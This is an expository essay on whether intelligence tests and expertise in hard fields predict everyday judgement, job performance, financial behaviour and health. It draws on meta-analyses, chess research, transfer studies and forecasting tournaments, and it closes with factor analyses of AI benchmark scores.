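Educated people have higher IQs on average, so a strong link between IQ and commonsensicality should have produced some difference between education levels. But the measure is noisy, which hides weak relations. Someone who agrees with the majority on 80 per cent of all claims could easily score anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent on a random 50. The two tests that did predict scores are also related to intelligence. Bates found that reflection problems measure intelligence well, although Meyer and colleagues showed that they also capture a tendency to stop and think that ordinary mathematics tests miss. A meta-analysis by Baker and colleagues (2014) found a correlation of 0.24 between intelligence and scores on the test with eyes.

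The larger problem is that most people can be wrong. Most people answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, so a test scored by majority vote would treat the correct answer as a lack of common sense. Predicting what others believe is useful for getting on with them and probably helps a good deal in judging people, but it is much less useful for decisions such as whether to buy a warranty.

### Ability, knowledge or disposition

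To establish a separate practical ability, researchers would have to show that people who are good at one practical task also tend to be good at unrelated ones, after allowing for *g* and experience. Wagner came closest in 1987. He gave undergraduates two tacit knowledge tests, one on business management and one on academic psychology, and the scores correlated at 0.58. Since the students had little experience of either career, knowledge specific to each field cannot easily explain this. But the two tests had the same format, and both were scored by how far answers were from experts' ratings, so a student who tended to give extreme ratings would have lost marks on both. The students may also have used general intelligence to work out what an expert would say.

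Local knowledge explains the other findings on practical skill more simply than a separate ability does. The handicappers needed help to apply their expertise elsewhere, and the market children could not use theirs on a school worksheet. The Kenyan children who knew the most about medicines had learned about them instead of something else. General intelligence may still affect how quickly people acquire such knowledge, but none of these studies measured that.

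Wise reasoning looks more like an unstable disposition. A simple instruction can get people to step back from a problem, but it doesn't teach them what to look for in a mortgage or a business partner. A brilliant specialist could lack either the tendency to step back or the relevant knowledge. Someone deciding whether to trust a mathematician's opinion of an investment would therefore learn more by asking how many investments the mathematician has made, how they turned out, and whose money is at stake this time than by giving them a test of practical intelligence.

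## Do test scores predict how people fare in work, money and health?

On average, people with higher intelligence test scores perform better at work, know more about money and have less illness later. Most of these correlations are modest, and estimates of the best-known one, with job performance, differ by a factor of more than two.

### Everyday life as a mental test

Linda Gottfredson, a critic of Sternberg, makes the fullest case that general ability matters in daily life. In *Why g matters* (1997), she describes *g* as essentially the ability to deal with complex information, and argues that everyday tasks, like test questions, differ in complexity. Some of her evidence comes from the 1993 National Adult Literacy Survey, which gave American adults simulated everyday tasks at five levels of difficulty.

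| Level | Adults whose skill peaked there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | Add up the entries on a bank deposit slip |
| 2 | 28% | Find the difference in price between two show tickets |
| 3 | 31% | Work out miles per gallon from a mileage record |
| 4 | 15% | Use a pamphlet to calculate a welfare benefit |
| 5 | 3% | Use a calculator to find the cost of carpeting a room |

About half of adults scored at level 2 or below. The carpet problem is hard even with a calculator, because people have to work out which figures to multiply. Such tasks are closer to everyday judgement than pattern puzzles are, but people who can do them may still make poor decisions, such as buying a carpet they can't afford.

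In *g, Jobs, and Life*, Gottfredson applied principal component analysis to ratings of what most American occupations demanded around 1970. The dominant component was overall complexity, which included combining information, planning and making decisions. Complex jobs also attract applicants with higher scores, with the median IQ rising from about 87 for factory packers to 120 for lawyers.

Gottfredson accepts that no single task in life is likely to depend heavily on *g*, but argues that many small effects add up. Suppose that each of 100 decisions correlates only 0.1 with *g*, and that the decisions are correlated with each other only through *g*, so the correlation between any two is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The formula for the correlation of a total score then gives a correlation of 0.71 between *g* and a person's overall record.

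But other influences add up too. If carelessness or lack of money also affects many of the decisions, so that any two decisions correlate at 0.05, the overall record correlates only 0.41 with *g*. Gottfredson points out that nothing else affects answers on an IQ test as consistently as *g* does. This is less likely to be true outside the test, where someone with rich parents or a careful temperament has the same advantage in decision after decision.

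### How 0.28 became 0.51

In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity. The figure comes from American studies of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. Consistent with Gottfredson's argument, the correlation was higher for professional and managerial jobs, at 0.58, and only 0.23 for unskilled ones. Richardson and Norgate (2015) point out in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* that psychologists regularly cite correlations of about 0.5 as evidence that IQ tests are valid, so the estimate matters beyond hiring.

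Researchers observed a correlation of 0.28 in the medium-complexity jobs. John Hunter, the second author, had raised it to 0.51 in an earlier analysis by making two corrections.

The first correction was for unreliable ratings. Most of the studies measured performance by asking supervisors to rate workers, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.28 ÷ √0.60 = 0.36. He did not correct for errors in the ability test, because an employer has to use the test as it is.

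The second correction was for range restriction, since the people in a job vary less in ability than the people who might apply for it. Hunter estimated that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores. If *U* is this ratio and *r* is the correlation after the first correction, the standard formula is:

corrected correlation = U × r ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

With U = 1.5 and r = 0.36, the result is 0.50, close to Hunter's published 0.51.

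### Why the estimate fell

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues accept the formula but reject the ratio of 1.5. In about 80 per cent of such studies, researchers test people who already have the job, so they don't know how much the applicants' scores varied. Hunter pooled employees from many jobs and used the spread of their scores as the applicants' spread. But scores in such a pool usually vary more than those of the applicants for any one job.

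The employers in these studies had also not used the test to choose their staff. If they had hired the top 30 per cent of applicants by interview, and interview performance correlated 0.5 with ability, the spread of ability among the people hired would still be 0.90 of the spread among applicants. That would justify raising the correlation by about a tenth, but Hunter raised it by 42 per cent. His correction implies a ratio of only 0.67, which would require employers to have rejected most applicants using something very close to an ability test. In 264 later studies that followed the same procedure, the ratio was 0.94.

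Sackett and colleagues therefore did not correct for range restriction in studies of ability tests. They included jobs at every level of complexity, and they added later American studies and two European reviews.

| Studies | Observed correlation | Corrected for unreliable ratings | Earlier estimate, also corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older American, medium-complexity jobs | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
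| Older American, all jobs | 0.25 | 0.32 | – |
| Later American, all jobs | 0.21 | 0.27 | – |
| European | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| British | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The average of the last four rows, weighted by sample size, is 0.31. Removing the correction for range restriction lowers the original figure from 0.51 to 0.36, which accounts for most of the difference.

All the American data are decades old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and reports an observed correlation of 0.16. Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for range restriction in the studies that tested applicants, raises it to 0.22. The figure may be lower because fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so supervisors' ratings depend more on how well people cooperate.

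Predictions about very able people depend heavily on the choice of estimate. Among people who score 3 standard deviations above average on the test, about 4 per cent would be below-average workers if the correlation between scores and job performance were 0.51, about 16 per cent if it were 0.31 and about 25 per cent if it were 0.22.

### The case for a higher figure

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that making no correction assumes there is no restriction. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national data on people applying for jobs, reduced by about 10 per cent because applicants for one job vary less. They also doubt that range restriction is much milder in studies of current employees than in studies that test applicants and follow them up. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise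 are the next red herring*, cite a large review of clerical jobs in which the average correlations were 0.21 for current employees and 0.23 for applicants. If restriction were much worse in the applicant studies, their correlations should have been lower. This suggests that restriction may be similar in the two kinds of study, but it could be small in both.

Employers can also select for ability without giving a test. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that they do this whenever they ask for a degree or hold an interview, and that people also drift towards jobs that suit their ability. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, examined 649 correlations from four periods and found that they fell steeply over time, which they attribute to rising education. Applicants for the same job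 have become more alike, partly because employers use degrees to screen them.

If this is right, 0.22 may be a good estimate for an employer choosing among graduates who have all applied for the same post. It would be too low an estimate of how much ability would matter if people from the whole population tried the job.

Cucina and Hayes think supervisors' ratings are a bigger problem, because office politics and limited opportunities to watch people work affect them. In older studies that had workers carry out job tasks in front of an observer, ability correlated 0.49 with performance, compared with 0.27 for ratings. Both figures are corrected for unreliable measurement but not for range restriction.

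Sackett and colleagues reply that such tests measure maximum performance, meaning what people can do when they try hard. A soldier who repairs a radio while an examiner ticks off each step will probably make an effort, but may be careless on an ordinary afternoon. The distinction is not absolute, since personality also predicts results on these tests to some extent. But everyday judgement is more like the soldier's work on an ordinary afternoon, because nobody is watching when someone decides whether to read a contract. Supervisors' ratings have faults, but they are probably the better guide to how much ability helps with everyday judgement.

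Narrower abilities also help predict job performance. In their meta-analysis *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) found that the abilities least correlated with *g* added substantially to predictions of how well people did their tasks, learned in training and helped colleagues. Two people with the same IQ can therefore differ predictably at work, depending on which abilities the job requires. Earlier researchers had concluded that narrow abilities added nothing to *g*. Nye, Ma and Wee suspected that this was because the narrow abilities most often tested were also the ones most closely related to *g*.

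Employers can also predict job performance fairly well without an ability test. When Sackett and colleagues combined six common selection methods, including an ability test, structured interviews and personality tests, the composite correlated 0.61 with performance. Leaving out the ability test reduced the correlation only to 0.56, partly because scores on some of the other methods also reflect ability.

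### Knowing about money and using it well

Test scores predict financial knowledge much better than they predict supervisors' ratings. In *The association between intelligence and financial literacy*, Callis, Gerrans and colleagues (2023) combined 64 results from 62,194 people and found a correlation of 0.62 between intelligence and financial literacy, after correcting for measurement error. Numeracy had the highest correlation with financial literacy, at 0.69, while acquired knowledge and reasoning with new material each had a correlation of 0.48.

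These tests include questions such as whether savings lose buying power when inflation is higher than the interest rate. Callis and colleagues excluded studies of what people did with their money, because behaviour such as keeping to a budget also depends on emotion and motivation. The 0.62 correlation is therefore good evidence that a mathematician will understand compound interest, but much weaker evidence that they will save for retirement. If financial literacy correlated 0.3 with sensible behaviour, and intelligence affected behaviour only through financial literacy, intelligence would correlate 0.19 with that behaviour.

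Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 results from 30 studies and found no credible association between cognitive ability and aversion to risk. They attribute the apparent links in some studies to participants' mistakes. Suppose an experiment offers ten choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and someone indifferent to risk would take the sure sum seven times. A confused participant who chooses at random will take it about five times, and researchers will wrongly conclude that this person likes gambling. If people with lower scores make more such mistakes, they will seem keener on risk in this experiment than they are.

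This suggests that ability helps people choose the option that fits their preferences, without making them more cautious. A highly intelligent trader who enjoys risk may calculate the odds correctly and still bet the family home.

### Illness decades later

*Multilevel multiverse meta-analysis indicates lower IQ as a risk factor* (Fries, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2025) combined 49 studies of more than 2.9 million people who took an intelligence test before age 21. They were 14 on average when tested, and researchers checked their health an average of about 34 years later. Testing people early makes it less likely that illness lowered their scores, although poor health in childhood could still have done so.

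An IQ score 15 points lower was associated with a 22 per cent higher risk of illness in the studies that tracked when people fell ill, and with 36 per cent higher odds of illness in the studies that compared odds. If 10 per cent of people with an IQ of 100 developed a disease over some period, a 22 per cent higher risk would mean that about 12 per cent of people with an IQ of 85 did. A difference of that size matters for a health service but is little help in predicting whether any one person will fall ill.

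The link also varied between illnesses. The odds of schizophrenia doubled with each 15-point drop, but a low score in adolescence may be an early sign of the illness, in which case better decisions would not have prevented it. The risk of heart disease rose by 22 per cent and that of diabetes by 27 per cent in the studies that tracked when illness began. Cancer had no clear link with IQ. Men outnumbered women by about ten to one, largely because many scores came from military conscription, and all the data came from rich countries.

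Accidents depend more directly on everyday decisions than most illnesses do. Gottfredson and Deary (2004) describe a study of 2,309 Australian veterans in which each extra IQ point predicted a 1 per cent lower risk of death by the age of 40, excluding deaths in combat, after the researchers controlled for 56 other variables. Road accidents were the main cause of death. Gottfredson's slides *Ways to Reduce the Learning* list road death rates of 147 per 10,000 for veterans with IQs of 80 to 85, 92 for those between 85 and 100, 52 for those between 100 and 115, and 51 for those above 115. Higher intelligence seems to have protected people up to about the average but added little protection beyond it, so the gap between people with IQs of 85 and 100 is poor evidence that driving keeps getting safer at much higher IQs.

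### Counting the results of bad decisions

Illness and poor job ratings have many causes besides bad judgement. In 2007, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues looked for outcomes that people could more plausibly have avoided. They gave people the decision-making tasks, which included tests of framing and sunk costs, and a questionnaire called the Decision Outcomes Inventory. It asks whether people have experienced particular bad outcomes, from throwing out spoiled food to declaring bankruptcy.

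The scoring counts only outcomes a person had the chance to experience, so nobody gets credit for avoiding eviction if they have never rented a home. Rare outcomes also count for more. If 95 per cent of people have avoided bankruptcy but only 20 per cent have avoided wasting food, going bankrupt adds 0.95 to a person's total and wasting food adds 0.20.

People who did better on the decision-making tasks reported fewer bad outcomes in their own lives, even after the researchers controlled for pattern reasoning and reading comprehension. This is some of the best evidence that laboratory tests of decision-making measure something useful that intelligence tests miss.

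However, one or two tests don't fully measure intelligence, so controlling for them doesn't remove all of its influence. If bad outcomes depended only on *g*, with a correlation of −0.3, and *g* correlated 0.75 with the decision-making tasks and 0.8 with a reasoning test, the tasks would correlate −0.23 with bad outcomes. After controlling for the reasoning test, the tasks would still predict bad outcomes with a coefficient of −0.13, even though *g* was the only relevant thing they measured. Using two ability tests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The questionnaire also asked about the past, so hardship could have worsened people's decision-making instead of resulting from it.

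### Schooling, family and personality

Schooling is a serious alternative explanation for the link between IQ and health. When Fries and colleagues combined only the results that adjusted for factors such as education and social class, the 22 per cent increase in risk fell to 19 per cent. The 36 per cent increase in odds fell to 8 per cent, with a margin of error that included no effect.

Adjusting for education can also remove part of the effect of intelligence. If intelligent children stay at school longer and learn there how to look after their health, intelligence contributes to their better health, but the adjustment will hide that contribution. But longer schooling also raises test scores, so some of the apparent effect of intelligence may be an effect of school.

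Genetic data can also help separate the effects of intelligence and education. In *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health*, genetic variants associated with intelligence predicted 11 conditions, including coronary artery disease, type 2 diabetes and lung cancer. After the researchers adjusted for variants associated with education, only the link with schizophrenia remained. The education variants also predicted lower body weight and less smoking, while the intelligence variants predicted neither. This suggests that education influences health more directly than intelligence does. However, the effect may not come from schooling itself, because genes that keep people in school may also make them more patient or diligent.

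Family background could affect test scores and later life separately. Rich parents can pay for a good school, then later help with a house deposit or a debt. *The resources that matter* makes the broader argument that money, knowledge, prestige and useful connections help people avoid whatever health risks exist at the time. Controlling for parents' income and occupation deals with part of the problem, but these measures miss much of what parents do for their children.

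Conscientiousness, a personality trait, has almost no correlation with intelligence, so it does little to explain why intelligent people fare better. But it does correlate with job performance. Schmidt and Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.31, which may be too high for the same reasons as their figure for ability. Conscientiousness therefore helps to explain why people with the same test score fare so differently.

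## Does expertise in a hard field carry over to judgement outside it?

A physicist might have better everyday judgement than other people for two reasons. People who become physicists tend to be able already, and years of studying physics might also teach them habits of thought that are useful elsewhere. The second reason depends on transfer, the effect of learning one thing on performance at another. If only the first applies, an equally able person who had never studied physics would have the same advantage.

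Students who choose a hard subject can differ greatly from their peers from the start. Attridge and Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, compared English students who had just begun advanced mathematics at about 16 with others who had chosen English literature. The mathematics students averaged 9.6 out of 18 on a test of pattern reasoning, compared with 6.9 for the literature students, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. They also avoided the tempting wrong answer on an average of 1.8 of the three Cognitive Reflection Test problems, compared with 0.9. Someone who compared the two groups only a few years later might wrongly attribute this initial advantage to studying mathematics.

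### What a chess master knows

Chess is the standard subject for research on expertise because tournament ratings measure skill objectively. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master replaced far more pieces than weaker players did when the position came from a real game, but this advantage largely disappeared when the pieces stood on random squares. A better general memory would have helped with both kinds of position.

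Chase and Simon concluded that chess masters remember familiar groups of pieces, called chunks. According to *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, the pieces in a chunk attack or defend one another or stand close together. A master knows tens of thousands of chunks and recognises them at sight, much as a fluent reader recognises words. This knowledge takes years to acquire and does not help a master read a contract.

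Chess skill is also only weakly related to general ability. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies covering 1,779 people and found an average correlation of 0.24, so ability accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in skill. The correlation was 0.35 for numerical ability and only 0.13 for visuospatial ability, which one might expect to matter more on a board.

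The correlation between chess skill and reasoning with new material was 0.32 in samples of young people and 0.11 in samples of adults. Perhaps reasoning ability helps beginners learn, and knowledge of the game matters more later. But all the adults were ranked tournament players and most of the young people were not, so the difference could be due to age, skill or both. The ranked players' ratings also varied less than usual, with a standard deviation of 148 points rather than 200. Correcting for this would raise the correlation among ranked players from 0.14 to about 0.19, still well below the 0.32 among unranked players.

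### Teaching chess, music and memory

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests. If cognitive ability correlates 0.54 with resistance to reasoning errors, players should be about 0.27 standard deviations better than non-players at avoiding them, even if learning chess did not improve their reasoning outside the game.

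To find out whether chess makes people more able, researchers have to teach it to some people and not to others. Sala and Gobet combined the results of experiments in which children took chess or music lessons or did working-memory exercises. They distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills such as driving two models of car, from far transfer, between loosely related skills such as chess and arithmetic. The table gives the average far-transfer benefit in standard deviations.

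| Training | All studies | Compared with children who had no substitute activity | Compared with children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last column is the fairest test, because any new activity can excite children or make them expect to improve. In that column, the benefits of music and working memory training are indistinguishable from zero, although a true benefit of about 0.1 would also fit the data. Chess appears to have the largest effect overall, but only one chess study made this comparison. Working memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of comparison, so the experiments could detect transfer to similar tasks.

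A course for children is weak evidence about the effects of a career, and there is less evidence about adults. *The effect of chess on cognition* compared 19 chess players with 19 other people who had similar general knowledge, and found a significant difference on one of 27 measures, about as many as chance alone would produce. But with groups this small, the study would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation on any given measure about two times in three.

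Sala and Gobet explain the results with an old theory that transfer depends on how many features two activities share. Under this theory, learning a field should improve everyday judgement only if the field teaches something that everyday decisions also require.

### Statistics, law and chemistry

Expertise in statistics is a good candidate for carrying over to everyday judgement, because people often encounter small samples and misleading comparisons in daily life. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan, then retested many of them two years later.

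In one question, participants had to explain why the leading baseball batter averages about .450 after two weeks of the season, although nobody has ever kept that up for a whole season. The best answer is that a high average after so few games may be luck. In another, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12 per cent. The most damaging reply is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two most similar cities nearby. Other questions tested conditional reasoning (reasoning about "if … then" statements). In one of these, participants had to decide which passengers' health forms an airport official must turn over to enforce a vaccination rule.

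Psychology and medical students improved at both kinds of reasoning. Law students improved only at conditional reasoning, and chemistry students improved at neither. Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students in psychology and chemistry at another university, UCLA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, adjusted for entrance scores.

| Field | Statistics and research methods, first year | Third year | Conditional reasoning, first year | Third year |
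|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social science branches | 41 | 64 | 33 | 52 |
| Psychology, natural science branches | 47 | 36 | 53 | 36 |
| Chemistry | 29 | 34 | 39 | 31 |

None of the declines was statistically significant, and some groups had fewer than ten people. But chemistry students did not improve at either university, which makes it less likely that a large benefit was missed because the samples were small.

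Lehman and colleagues attribute the pattern to what students practise in each field. Medical students learn that tests give false positives, and that coffee can look harmful because smokers tend to drink more of it. Law students practise reasoning about permissions and obligations. Chemists early in their training have "the luxury of not being confronted with messy problems". A field can therefore be very hard without teaching students what they need for everyday judgement.

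The students had chosen their fields, so psychology students may have been more willing to learn statistics than chemists would have been. Test-takers were also told that they had problems to solve. In *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, Neilens (2005) taught people that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and they then gave more analytic answers to everyday problems. But the training eliminated bias only in their written justifications, so people can learn to give a good statistical reason without always letting it guide their judgement.

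### A year of advanced mathematics

Plato thought that training in arithmetic made even dull people quicker at other things. To test a modern version of this idea, Attridge and Inglis had 44 mathematics students and 38 literature students judge inferences from rules such as "if there is a T on the card, then there is a 7" twice, a year apart. The mathematics course did not teach this kind of logic. Of 929 examination questions from such courses, only one contained an explicit "if … then" sentence.

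| Inference from the rule | Valid? | Mathematics students after a year |
|---|---|---|
| There is a T, so there is a 7 | Yes | Accepted it more often |
| There is no T, so there is no 7 | No | Accepted it less often |
| There is a 7, so there is a T | No | Accepted it less often |
| There is no 7, so there is no T | Yes | Accepted it less often |

The changes were between 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations, and the literature students showed no significant change. The mathematics students became better at rejecting the two fallacies but worse at recognising one of the valid inferences. Attridge and Inglis suggest that school mathematics mostly trains people to start from an assumption and work forwards, as in solving an equation. The last inference in the table requires working backwards.

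The study used only letters and numbers, so it can't show whether the change extends to ordinary subjects. If it does, a year of mathematics would affect how people reason from a premise such as "fraudulent companies always file their accounts late". They would be less likely to conclude, wrongly, that a company with late accounts must be a fraud, but also less likely to see that a company with punctual accounts is not one.

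The mathematics students did not improve significantly more than the literature students on the pattern reasoning test or the Cognitive Reflection Test. Their course seems to have changed how they handled one kind of statement without making them more intelligent or more inclined to check their answers.

### The Nobel disease

Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on chemical bonds. In 1941 he had developed a kidney disease, which he controlled with a low-protein, salt-free diet and vitamin supplements. He credited the supplements. He later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer. As evidence, he and a colleague reported that 100 cancer patients who took it survived longer than 1,000 who did not, but they had not matched the two groups for age or stage of cancer. When three double-blind trials found no benefit, Pauling dismissed them.

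*Nobelists Gone Wild* (Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, 2021) describes Pauling and six other science laureates who held baseless beliefs for much of their careers. Sceptics call this pattern the Nobel disease. Kary Mullis, who invented the standard method for copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS and believed in astrology. The physicist Brian Josephson has supported research on telepathy.

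Pauling's mistakes were failures to separate one cause from another, the skill that chemistry students in the Michigan study did not improve at. That fits the idea that expertise is specific, but some of the other cases fit it badly. Luc Montagnier, who shared a prize for discovering HIV, made strange claims about the DNA of viruses and bacteria, which is close to his own subject. A longer list in the same chapter includes Egas Moniz for promoting lobotomy, the work that won him the prize. Another laureate promoted a dietary supplement for a company that had paid him at least $15 million by 2012, so money could explain his case just as well as poor reasoning.

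Lilienfeld and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, because one clear example is enough to show that great scientific ability doesn't guarantee good judgement about everything. They accept that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to such beliefs than other scientists. Their claim that intelligence is largely or entirely uncorrelated with most cognitive biases is too strong, given the latent correlations of 0.5 or more between intelligence and rationality.

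To show that brilliance raises the risk, researchers would need to know how common such beliefs are among comparable but less brilliant people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in Folkvett's *Nobelprissjukan* (2020) that a magazine article by Lilienfeld and colleagues listed 16 cases among just over 600 science laureates. That is 2.7 per cent, which he considers unremarkable given how widespread these ideas are in society. Their chapter lists 21 cases, or about 3.5 per cent.

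This comparison with the public is also unfair, but in the opposite direction. Pollsters can ask everyone in a survey about astrology, whereas a laureate gets on the list only by expressing an odd belief publicly and persistently, so the true figure for laureates could be much higher than 3.5 per cent. A better comparison group would be scientists of similar age and fame who never won the prize, with researchers searching equally hard for their odd beliefs. If that search found such beliefs in 5 per cent of them, the 21 cases would suggest that laureates are less prone to odd beliefs.

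Even a higher rate among laureates would not show that brilliance caused it. The prize brings attention and may make people overconfident, although Josephson took up transcendental meditation several years before he won his. Hansson cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks ageing scientists too often move into fields they have not mastered. Either explanation could apply to someone of more ordinary ability who became famous or changed fields late in life.

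### Forecasting world events

Political forecasting is closer to everyday judgement than chess is, because forecasters have incomplete information and the rules can change. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2005) asked professionals to estimate the chances of events up to five years ahead, such as a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev or a peaceful end to apartheid. The professionals often struggled to beat simple statistical rules, or even chance. Experts who drew on many ideas were less overconfident than those who relied on one big theory.

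Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, report better results from a two-year tournament sponsored by a research agency of the American intelligence services. The 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Mellers and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened:

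Brier score = sum over possible outcomes of (stated probability − result)²

The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and its result, which is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. Lower scores are better. Participants averaged 0.30, but would have scored 0.53 by giving every outcome the same probability. On yes-or-no questions, someone who always gave the correct answer a probability of 61 per cent would score 0.30.

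Some forecasters were consistently better than others. Mellers and colleagues picked out the best and worst hundred after 25 questions had closed, and the two groups still differed by about half a standard deviation on the remaining questions. People who did well on questions about one region or time span also tended to do well on others, so there was a general factor in forecasting too.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
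|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

The correlation between intelligence and forecasting accuracy is probably higher in the general population than in this sample, because all the participants had degrees and they did about as well as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Measurement error also lowers the correlation, and correcting for it raises the figure for the pattern reasoning test alone from 0.23 to about 0.29. Even so, intelligence predicted accuracy less well than whether people kept their forecasts up to date. Actively open-minded thinking predicted accuracy only slightly, and whether people rated themselves as thinkers with many ideas or one big theory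 did not predict it significantly.

The high correlation for updating needs careful interpretation, because people who revise a forecast have seen more news, which makes prediction easier. When Mellers and colleagues analysed only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared. Frequent updating is therefore more a sign of diligence than of unusual foresight, though diligence is valuable when people can change a decision.

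It is less clear whether practice helped. People who attempted more questions were not more accurate. But the correlation between pattern reasoning and accuracy fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. This may be because practice gradually made up for differences in ability, or because the later questions measured skill less well.

The evidence for training and teamwork is stronger, because Mellers et al. (2014) assigned forecasters to these conditions at random. The training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking. Training had a correlation of 0.17 with accuracy, so if the groups were equal in size, trained forecasters did about a third of a standard deviation better than untrained ones. Teamwork improved accuracy by about 0.6 standard deviations. A specialist who decides alone may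 therefore do worse than a less able person who discusses the question with others.

### Why everyday judgement is hard to learn

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop real skill only if a domain is regular enough to learn from and they get enough practice at it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments kind when feedback is prompt and accurate, and wicked when it is missing or misleading. Chess is a very kind environment because the rules never change, both players know what counts as winning, and a bad move often loses a piece within minutes. A surgeon finds out within hours whether a patient is bleeding, but may take years to discover that a business partner is lying.

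Feedback in everyday life is often incomplete as well as slow. An employer sees how the people they hire perform but not how the rejected applicants would have done. People also rarely repeat important decisions often enough to separate skill from luck. Suppose one way of choosing business partners works 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Someone would have to try each method nearly 400 times to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

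The goal can be unclear too. The rules of chess set the player's goal, but someone choosing between a better-paid job and living near their parents has to decide what would count as a good result. They may change their mind about that afterwards, which makes it hard to learn from the outcome.

People can fail to apply what they know because they don't recognise the type of problem. For example, a statistician who knows that two rolls are too few to tell whether a die is fair may still judge a new colleague after two conversations. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, found that people are more likely to reason statistically when the role of chance is clear or their culture encourages it.

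Experience in poor conditions can even make judgement worse. Mellers and colleagues cite a study by Valerie Reyna and others in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing effects than university students. The analysts may have picked up bad habits from work in which they seldom learned of their mistakes, but they may also have been more susceptible before they took the job.

The tournament made political forecasting much easier to learn from than it normally is. Every question had a deadline and a definite answer, and participants saw their scores throughout. People could do something similar by writing down the probability that a builder will finish on time or a friend will repay a loan, then checking what happened. This would work best for small, frequent decisions, because the forecasters answered an average of 121 questions in two years and people make large decisions,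 such as buying a house, far less often.

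## Do AI systems that solve hard problems also handle simple ones?

AI systems now raise the same question as the brilliant but foolish specialist, because they do very hard tasks well and some easy ones badly. Researchers call this uneven profile jaggedness. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026, yet models from several companies still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture.

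Most of these systems are large language models. They learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers compare the models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. Researchers can therefore run the factor analysis that psychologists use on people, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test.

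### A general factor across models

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes an early analysis of this kind, which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published in 2024. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a stronger general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

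In people, *g* usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in a battery of tests. But the models in these studies differ far more than the people who take a typical test battery. Some were among the best available and others were weak at everything. A sample that mixed six-year-olds with university students would also produce a very strong general factor, because a wide range of ability raises the correlations between tests, just as a restricted range lowers them.

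Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component explained 90 per cent of the variance. Under a factor model, the figure would be about 87 per cent if the correlations were all equal.

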